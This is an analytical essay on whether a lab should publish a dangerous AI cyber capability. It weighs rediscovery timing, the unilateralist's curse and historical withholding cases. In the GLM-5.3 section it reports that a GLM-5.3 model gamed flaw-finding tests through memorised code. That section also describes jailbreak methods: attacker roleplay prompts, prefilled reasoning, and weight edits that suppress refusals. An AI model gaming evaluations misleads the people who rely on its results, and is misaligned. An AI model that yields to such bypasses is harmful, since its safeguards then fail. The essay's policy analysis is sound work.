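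Developers can also warn each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In 2025 it announced an agreement under which its members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If two members received reports of the same weakness, they could find that out by sharing information and then warn the rest. The agreement is between companies, so outside finders would still depend on a member to tell them about each other. Developers outside the forum would need another source of warnings.

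In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) propose a broader system, with a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect researchers from legal threats, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. One of their reasons is that *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, can work on several companies' models. A centre that received all these reports could notice when two groups had found the same flaw, put them in touch and warn developers whom neither group had considered.

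Such a centre would have to decide how widely to send a warning when no complete fix exists. Warning only a few developers leaves others exposed, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. The centre could first test the reported attack on many models, then send the full details only to developers whose models fail and general advice to the companies that build on those models. For models that anyone can download, it could warn the original developer but would have no list of the people running copies.

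## Does expecting others to find it justify publishing a dangerous AI capability?

The cases so far have involved flaws that somebody could repair or at least work around. Deciding whether to publish is harder when a group discovers a *dangerous capability*, an ability of an AI system that could cause serious harm if misused. Suppose a laboratory finds a cheap way to train small, freely available models to write working exploits. It knows several rivals are trying similar things, and some of its researchers want to publish the method at once.

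The argument for publishing is that others will soon have the result, so secrecy prevents little harm, while publication helps defenders prepare now. AI researchers argued much the same in 2019, after OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how a University of Washington team published Grover, a fake news generator, because they reasoned that malicious people could easily build one anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

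*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) defends publishing its research on manipulating AI search engines partly on the grounds that companies already sell such manipulation. This is a better reason than expecting others to find the method, because readers can check whether the service is on sale.

### Where the comparison with software flaws fails

The 2019 researchers borrowed much of their reasoning from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe set out the conditions under which that reasoning works. Publication adds little danger if attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't use it. It improves safety if defenders lacked the knowledge, a good defence exists, and that defence is easy to spread.

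Software flaws often meet these conditions, since a patch removes the flaw and reaches users over the internet. Discoveries in other fields meet them less well. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building with ones that had no master key. A uranium centrifuge design meets the conditions even less well, since it helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a shelter.

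Shevlane and Dafoe expected many misuses of AI to be hard to patch, like the locks. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This works because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that can't be patched. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but someone would have to monitor calls, and the software would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication helps misuse more than it helps prevent it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and that this happens more often in AI than in computer security.

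The laboratory's exploit-writing method falls in between. Maintainers can patch the software it attacks, but each patch removes only one flaw, and people can still use the method to find others. The laboratory also can't recall a method that people have read or a model that they have downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for detecting vulnerabilities may also help attackers, and that how to tilt the balance towards defence remains an open question.

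The third premise also assumes that someone will use the published attack to build a defence. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field's incentives favour attack research over defence research, but accepts that attack research may reasonably come first when researchers don't yet understand the threat. The threat from an exploit-writing model is fairly clear, so another demonstration adds less than a tool that helps maintainers write and test patches.

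### Four things to publish

The laboratory could announce only that small models can learn to write exploits. It could also report how well its model performed, for example that it succeeded on 60 of 100 test flaws. It could describe the training method, or it could release the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with suitable computers can run a copy.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what the laboratory publishes. A scientific insight mainly helps skilled groups that had nearly reached it. Code helps less skilled people, and model weights help people who couldn't afford to train the model.

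| What the laboratory publishes | What defenders gain | Which attackers gain most |
|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists | A warning | Skilled groups that doubted it was possible |
| Its measured level | A sense of how urgent the problem is | Skilled groups deciding whether to invest |
| The method | A way to reproduce the attack and test defences | Groups with the skill and computers to repeat the training |
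| The weights | A tool to run on their own code | People who could not have trained the model |

The laboratory could also choose an option between these rows, such as letting approved users run the model on its own computers and withdrawing access from anyone who misuses it.

Recent papers draw similar lines between what to share and what to withhold. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports the threat but omits some operational details, and describes a process for giving vetted researchers access. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* publishes its measurements but not its templates for generating content. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some testing for dangerous capabilities as being of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. *The Past and Future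 of AI Scientists* (2026) supports restricting the release of procedural information only when it is exceptionally dangerous, since broad suppression could hold back medicine and defensive research.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half released their source code or prompts, but only eight took a concrete protective step, such as reporting the flaws they found, vetting access or giving defenders advice specific to language models. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) proposes that anyone who publishes an offensive capability from high-risk research on deceptive AI must publish defensive ones with it. The same requirement would be a fair test of a group's claim that it is publishing to help defenders.

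### How long until somebody else publishes?

"Soon" could mean next week or in three years. Suppose *k* other groups are working on the problem and each makes the discovery at an average rate of *r* times a year. Together they make *kr* discoveries a year. If a group that succeeds publishes with probability *q*, publications arrive at a rate of *krq* a year, and the average wait for the first one is

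1 / (*krq*) years.

| Other groups (*k*) | Rate per group (*r*) | Chance of publishing (*q*) | Average wait until another group has it | Average wait until another group publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 months | 2.4 months |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 months | 12 months |

The actual wait can differ widely from the average. When the average wait is 12 months, there is a 22% chance that somebody publishes within three months and a 37% chance that nobody has published after a year. The formula also assumes that a group that has kept quiet can rediscover the result and decide again, but real groups will often decide once and stick to it. If four groups each decide once, independently, with a 50% chance of keeping quiet, there is a 1 in 16 chance that none of them ever publishes.

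Groups that independently discover a dangerous capability won't necessarily publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret.

The groups' own decisions also affect *q*. If all of them publish because they expect the others to, *q* rises to 1 and the wait in the first row falls from 12 months to 6. Every group will then feel that its expectation was correct. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard the expectation that another group will soon publish the same work, and to ask instead what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".

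That rule works well when the laboratory only has a general expectation that others will publish, but it is too strict when the laboratory knows the date. If a rival's paper on the same method is due at a conference on Thursday, the laboratory gains only a few days by waiting, whatever it would prefer the whole field to do. It should consider a specific publication that it can date, but not a feeling that someone is bound to publish eventually.

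### When the groups are not independent

The formula also assumes that the groups' discoveries are independent, but AI laboratories read the same papers and often build on the same models. Suppose the ten groups in the second row of the table form two sets of five, and each set always makes the discovery together. Discoveries then happen twice a year instead of ten times, and each time five groups decide whether to publish. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or 97%. The average wait rises from 2.4 months to about 6.2.

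However, the laboratory's own discovery may be a sign that one of these moments has arrived. If its researchers succeeded a week after a new base model came out, other groups with the same model may be only days behind. The laboratory should therefore work out what made its discovery possible and when its rivals gained access to it.

Announcing the result can also speed up rivals. If news that small models can write exploits leads rivals to work twice as fast, the wait in the first row falls from 12 months to 6, even if the laboratory reveals nothing about its method. The effect is probably largest when rivals doubted that the goal was possible. If they were already confident and close, they learn little from the announcement, so the laboratory can warn the public at less risk.

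The gap between closed and downloadable models gives a rough idea of current lead times. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in July 2026 that the best downloadable models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its tests between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Commey (2026) cites these figures in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* but warns that a gap between release dates does not show how long an attacker needs to get a model and use it. The gap also starts at the closed model's release, so if the developer had kept the model secret for a while beforehand, its lead was longer.

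### Rivals are not attackers

When the laboratory says that "others" will soon have the method, it usually means rival laboratories, which have skilled staff and expensive computers that a typical criminal group lacks. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging the danger by the most capable wrongdoers alone. A state may be able to repeat the research, but many other attackers cannot. Even a state that could rebuild a model from a paper might not have come up with the idea on its own.

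Commey compares how much a release adds for each kind of user. The release makes a difference only to a user who would otherwise still lack an equivalent model. As in the earlier formula for rediscovery, Commey assumes that a user would obtain one at a constant rate of λ a year, so the chance of still lacking one after *t* years is e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. In one example, an attacker would need five years on average to obtain an equivalent model, and a defender would need eight months. After one year, there is an 82% chance that the attacker would still lack one and a 22% chance that the defender would, so the release adds about 3.7 times as much for the attacker.

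Commey's main example assumes the opposite order, with a well-equipped attacker needing about 13 months on average to get the model and a defender about 17. After a year, the attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking the model and the defender 50%, so a release adds more for the defender if the model is equally useful to both. But Commey also considers opportunistic attackers, who have hardly any other way to get such a model and therefore gain almost its full benefit from a release. That one advanced attacker has an equivalent model is therefore a weak reason to release it to everyone else.

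These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Commey also compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders a head start in 31.3%, restricted access in 18.3%, and releasing weights with few restrictions in 6.8%. The share for restricted access ranged from 7.7% to 32.3% when Commey narrowed or widened the assumptions, so the percentages are not the chances that each policy is right. The comparison does show that a general case for or against release depends heavily on its assumptions.

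### What defenders do with the time

Waiting is useful only if defenders use the time. Suppose they finish their protection at an average rate of μ a year. If both rates stay constant, the chance that they finish before another group publishes is

μ / (μ + *krq*).

If defenders need six months on average, μ is 2. They finish first 67% of the time when the average wait for another publication is 12 months, but only 29% of the time when it is 2.4 months. If they cut their average to two months, these figures rise to 86% and 55%. If the laboratory tells no defenders, μ is close to zero and waiting does little more than postpone the harm.

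Commey's version also counts attackers who get an equivalent model without publication. In one example, defenders need two years on average, and attackers need three months on average to get such a model. There, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and an unlimited one wouldn't do much better.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) treats the release of a model as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The defender must find a flaw and get a patch onto users' machines, while the attacker needs only a working exploit. When both sides get each new model on the same day, attacks become more frequent as the models improve, and the defender is hardly better off. Giving the model to the defender first works better than releasing it publicly or withholding it from both. For the change from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, the best head start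 is about 168 days.

That figure is not a reliable guide for the laboratory in the example. Landolt and colleagues estimated each model's skills using a panel of five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1. Their game also has only one laboratory, so the attacker cannot get an equivalent model from a rival during the head start. With ten rivals, as in the second row of the table, somebody would probably publish long before the 168 days ended.

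There is some evidence of what real defenders do with early access. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave large American companies early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these companies with Chinese and Russian technology companies that could not get the model. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and vendors took no longer to fix reported flaws than before. The share of these companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

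The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell only because more flaws were disclosed, while the number exploited did not change. If a company discloses twice as many flaws and attackers use as many as before, the share halves without any attack having been prevented. Mosk's results are good evidence that the extra disclosures did not lead to more attacks, but weaker evidence that early access reduced attacks, though some of the flaws that defenders removed might have caused harm later. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the patches.

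### What secrecy costs

Anyone the laboratory leaves out has to defend themselves without the new tool. Independent researchers did not get access to Mythos Preview. Mosk found that researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code then reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. This shift may have helped the other companies, but the researchers still had to use weaker models on their code.

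Restrictions can also block defenders in an emergency. After an AI agent broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. Commey reports that the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, a downloadable model they ran themselves. This is a good argument for giving emergency teams a suitable model in advance, but it doesn't follow that everyone needs one. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on commercial models.

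Secrecy also makes a laboratory's claims harder to check. A company might exaggerate a dangerous capability for publicity, or call a model too dangerous to release because selling access is more profitable. Commey points out that restricted access brings in subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer. Companies can also have selfish reasons to release too much, such as weakening a competitor.

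But outsiders can check a claim without the public getting the method. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both tested Mythos Preview while access was restricted. Mosk reports that it scored 57.2 on the American centre's test of exploit writing, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Such tests show whether the capability is real, but they don't replace the much larger number of researchers who might find mistakes in the method or think of a better defence.

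If the laboratory expects others to find the method, it should give defenders and outside testers access immediately, but that expectation is only a weak reason to publish the method. The laboratory should announce the capability and its measured level once the announcement would no longer help rivals much. The case for publishing the method is stronger once defenders have protection in place or another group has published something equivalent. The laboratory should release the weights last, because they help the least skilled attackers most.

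### The unilateralist's curse

The laboratory's judgement that publication is safe could still be wrong, and its rivals have to make the same judgement. Suppose that publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each of *n* groups that have it wants to do the right thing, but has a chance *p* of mistakenly judging publication safe. One mistake is enough to make the method public, so the chance that this happens is

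1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p* is 0.1, at least one group publishes in 41% of cases when there are five groups, and in 88% when there are 20. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. In the model, the most optimistic group determines whether publication happens, even though no group is selfish or reckless. This resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it and pay too much.

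A group that thinks publication is harmful, but publishes because of the 88% figure, makes a likely harm certain and usually makes it happen sooner. So the figure doesn't support the first premise, even though somebody will probably publish anyway.

If the laboratory believes that several rivals already have the method, it should also ask why none of them has published. They may still be writing their papers, or they may have judged the method too dangerous to publish. The more confident the laboratory is that others found the method first, the more seriously it should take the second explanation.

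The formula assumes that the groups' errors are independent. If all 20 relied on the same faulty safety test, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication would stay at 10%. The groups' errors are probably partly correlated. For example, the method's danger might be equally likely to be easy to see, giving each group a 2% chance of error, or easy to miss, giving each an 18% chance. The average chance of error is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of 20 groups publishes falls from 88% to about 66%.

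### Remedies and objections

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy for the unilateralist's curse. Groups can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can correct for the curse by asking what it would conclude if it knew it was the most optimistic group. Or they can defer to something other than their own judgment, such as an existing institution or a majority vote.

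A vote helps much more when errors are independent. With five groups and a 10% chance of error each, a majority wrongly approves publication in only 0.9% of cases, compared with 41% when each group can publish on its own. A vote helps less when the groups share errors. In the example with easy and difficult dangers, the majority of five is wrong in 2.2% of cases. A comment on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a blog post critical of the theory, argues that if most people take their opinion from the same guru, their majority is not much better than the guru's single opinion.

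Simultaneous discovery makes a vote harder to organise, because the groups may not know about each other and explaining the method to the other voters could itself spread the danger. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a group in this position imagine how a vote would go and act on the result. They also discuss who should have a vote. If only groups with the method can take part, the vote leaves out researchers who stopped working on it because they thought it dangerous, and everyone an attack would affect.

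Requiring every group to agree would create the opposite problem. If publication would be beneficial, but each of five groups independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it harmful, at least one group would block it in 41% of cases.

Some critics doubt that the unilateralist's curse affects rational people at all, since they would take others' behaviour into account. A commenter on *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* replies that taking it into account is already a form of the remedy.

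A more serious objection is that much progress began with people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle in the past might not have made the world better, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. They also suggest that scholars used to defer too much to authority, so a bias towards acting alone may have been a useful correction. Science now rewards those who publish first, so that correction is less necessary.

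Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* but thinks institutions often make the curse harmless. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new malaria drug can safely pass it on, because many later tests check for side effects. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and places future AI in all three groups. Unlike the drug, the laboratory's method would not go through any later tests before attackers could use it.

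## How long has withholding a dangerous result worked?

A laboratory that keeps its exploit-writing method secret can only guess how long it will stay ahead. Four earlier cases give some idea. The shortest lead lasted about two weeks, until a rival team published, and the longest lasted six months, until outsiders copied the work.

| Withheld result | Start | What ended the wait | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
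| Neutrons from nuclear fission | March 3, 1939 | A rival team published on March 18 | 15 days |
| Bird flu that spreads between ferrets | December 20, 2011 | Journals published on May 2 and June 22, 2012, after official advisers changed their minds | 4½ and 6 months |
| The largest GPT-2 model | February 14, 2019 | Students released a copy on August 22; OpenAI released the original on November 5 | 6 and 9 months |
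| Claude Mythos Preview's exploit-building | April 2026 | Z.ai launched a downloadable model with similar results in August | About 4 months |

### Neutrons from fission, 1939

In early 1939 physicists had just learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, the new neutrons could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. On March 3, Leo Szilard and Walter Zinn at Columbia University in New York detected such neutrons. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris were running similar experiments.

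Szilard wrote to Joliot on February 2 to suggest holding back such results, and promised to cable if the physicists in America agreed to do so, but no cable came. Joliot's group sent its paper to *Nature* on March 8, and it appeared on March 18. The two Columbia groups had sent their own papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, with a request to delay publication.

At the end of March, Szilard's circle tried again and cabled Paris with a formal proposal. British physicists were willing to cooperate. Joliot's group answered that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work in Washington. The Columbia papers came out on April 15. A week later the Paris group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split, which made a chain reaction look likely.

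The two-week delay was too short for anyone to make much use of it. On April 24, two physicists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of nuclear explosives. They might have written even without the Paris papers, since German chemists had discovered fission and published the discovery themselves.

Secrecy worked better after the war began. In 1940 Fermi found that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists relied on their own misleading measurement and pursued heavy water, which was very scarce, instead of graphite. Joliot's group also became more careful, and in October 1939 it deposited a sealed note on chain reactions with the French Academy of Sciences so that it could later prove its priority. Someone who finds a vulnerability can now do much the same with a hash.

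American physicists successfully withheld their fission results, but the lack of papers was itself a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that they had stopped publishing, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

### The bird flu papers, 2011–2012

H5N1 bird flu has killed around half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 two groups independently made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*.

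On December 20, the US government's biosecurity advisers made their recommendation public. They wanted the journals to print the conclusions but leave out the methods and the mutations that would let someone repeat the work. The full details would go only to people who needed them, such as public health officials. The journals held the papers while the government tried to arrange this.

The redaction could have hidden only part of the result. Fouchier had described his work at a conference in September, including the old technique of passing a virus from one ferret to the next until it adapts. A skilled virologist could learn from this that the goal was possible and roughly how to reach it, though not which mutations to look for.

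The advisers reversed their position on March 30, 2012, after reading revised papers. They backed publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier had clarified that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air. Health officials also argued that the mutations would help them recognise dangerous strains in the wild. Nobody had found a practical way to share the details with only a selected group.

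The delay gave governments and scientists time to decide on oversight. Flu researchers paused this kind of experiment in January 2012 for 60 days, then extended the pause to a year. The US government issued a policy for reviewing risky biological research in March 2012. But the people who monitor flu outbreaks mostly could not get the details, so they could do little with the extra months. No third group forced publication, so the case is weak evidence about how long the secret would have lasted.

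### GPT-2, 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for the time. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August while it watched for misuse and four universities studied the risks.

Other groups were close to reproducing the model because OpenAI had published the general method. On August 20, OpenAI released a half-size version, leaving only the full-size model withheld. Two days later, the two students at Brown University released their copy of the full-size model and estimated that repeating the training would cost about $50,000. OpenAI released its own full-size model on November 5, eleven weeks after the copy.

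At that point, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI also concluded that coordination between laboratories was difficult but possible.

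The copy shows that the delay could not have lasted much longer. The lack of misuse after both releases suggests that there was little harm to prevent, though OpenAI had less evidence of that in February.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger when it restricted Mythos Preview. It had asked its models to write exploits for flaws it gave them in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Anthropic reports that its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

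Anthropic withheld the whole model from the public and gave it to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says it did so because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent people from misusing such a model. Anthropic expected other companies to develop similar models soon and wanted to give defenders a head start.

OpenAI was the closest known rival. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete it, also in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited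 to one family of models.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the models were equally good. A model that succeeds 3 times out of 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. By late May, Mythos Preview had also finished a second simulated network, becoming the first model to complete both. It also kept a clear lead on the American centre's exploit-writing test. The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, so neither model's result shows that it could break into a well-defended company.

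In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, outperformed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on important tests. By then OpenAI, a major rival, had caught up with Anthropic, but it could still monitor its customers and withdraw their access.

### The lag of downloadable models

A developer has no such control over *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the source of the July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also ran them on its simulated networks. For each open-weight model, it then looked for the earlier closed model that had performed about as well.

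On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On the 32-step network attack, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks but did worse on the network attack. AISI trusted the network results less because it had fewer of them. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it had not tuned its setup for them.

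The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

All the matching closed models were older than Mythos Preview, so the July estimate could not show how long that model's lead in building exploits would last. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

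Tests of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, suggested that this jump would take longer. The tests used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a complete exploit for each of 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. CAISI, the American testing centre, scored Kimi K3 at 32%. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

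### Did GLM-5.3 catch up?

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. On September 29, Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper said that Glasswing had given defenders a head start before attackers had similar models, and that such models "have now arrived".

The detailed results mostly support this. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be chance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that in a second Anthropic test, the success rates were 4% for GLM-5.3, 6% for Mythos Preview, and zero for both Kimi K3 and the newer DeepSeek V4.1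 Flash.

Z.ai's own figures are less favourable to its model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports scores on ExploitBench of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. The two comparisons are compatible because Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's newer model, and its percentages seem to include partial progress towards an exploit, while Anthropic's counts include only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Anthropic's April model, but the newer one was further ahead.

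Memorised code may also have helped. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by noticing what has changed. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation does not necessarily favour GLM-5.3 in a comparison. It can, however, make both models look better at finding flaws than they are.

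Memory is less likely to explain the result of another of Anthropic's tests, in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. The model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. In a test with known flaws, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two of them in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a person's attention and at a cost of $20.40.

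Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in portraying Z.ai's model as dangerous. But CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports this estimate and a test by Irregular in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate test with somewhat different scenarios.

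Z.ai also tried withholding, delaying the release by two weeks for safety testing and planning to limit the most sensitive exploit features to approved partners. In Anthropic's tests, a prompt that told GLM-5.3 to play an attacker got past its safeguards 64% of the time, and writing the start of the model's reasoning for it worked 92% of the time. After Anthropic altered the weights to suppress refusals, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests. Some criminals can't afford the computers needed to run such a large model, but they could use the smaller version or rent a machine.

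### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3 but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI had classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety rules.

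Most of the public can therefore use Astra for other work, whereas Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from them altogether. But OpenAI's restriction depends on refusals and filters, and someone who gets around them may be able to use the withheld abilities long before a rival builds an equally capable model.

Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 was still some way behind Astra in October. If the lag of four to seven months also holds for Astra, a comparable open-weight model would appear between January and April 2027. Defenders could reasonably plan around that period, although the estimate is based on a few models and the lag had already shortened since 2025.

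### What defenders gained

Project Glasswing quickly produced more findings than people could handle. By May 22, Anthropic's partners had found over 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

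Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its count on May 22 shows where the work piled up.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| Researchers had checked them | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

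If the unchecked findings were as reliable as the checked ones, the search had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. Maintainers had heard about roughly 14% of these and patched 2%. These percentages are approximate because the number reported includes 175 findings that Anthropic passed on unchecked at the maintainers' request.

Anthropic pointed out that most reports were still well within their 90 days and that it had probably missed some patches. It also acknowledged a bottleneck, as a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and some maintainers had asked it to report more slowly. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic asked people to trust its figures without seeing the details.

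The backlog grew over the summer. By November 2, Anthropic knew of no patch for 4,458 of the flaws it had reported, across all severities. At the average pace since April, about 90 patches a month, clearing that backlog would take around four years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since many reports were recent, but even at three times that pace it would take well over a year.

Other counts are similarly mixed. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that 21 organisations reported about 1,500 high and critical CVEs in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, probably also contributed to that total, which does not show how much each programme added or how many users installed the patches. OpenAI's support for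 Calif's audit also led to the PHP repair.

By contrast, Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that VulnCheck could link only 126 published CVEs to Glasswing in the first half of 2026, out of more than 23,000 findings. Attackers had used one of the 126. Many findings were still unchecked or under embargo, so the small number of CVEs does not mean the other findings were false.

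### Was the head start useful?

Z.ai's success in August shows that Anthropic's lead was temporary. The lead could still have been useful, because attackers who could not get a comparable model elsewhere would have had to work without one from April to August. To show that withholding achieved nothing, a critic would need evidence that attackers already had the same ability in April, or that defenders would have done just as well if everyone had received the model at once.

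There is some evidence that others could match Mythos at finding flaws. Axios reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it, and Schneier rejected the claim that it was better at finding them than other models. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 had roughly matched it within about two months. Anthropic also said that publicly available models could find large numbers of flaws. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a tool based on one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7, companies used the model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. This is far more than the 75 patches for serious open-source flaws, mainly because the companies were fixing their own code.

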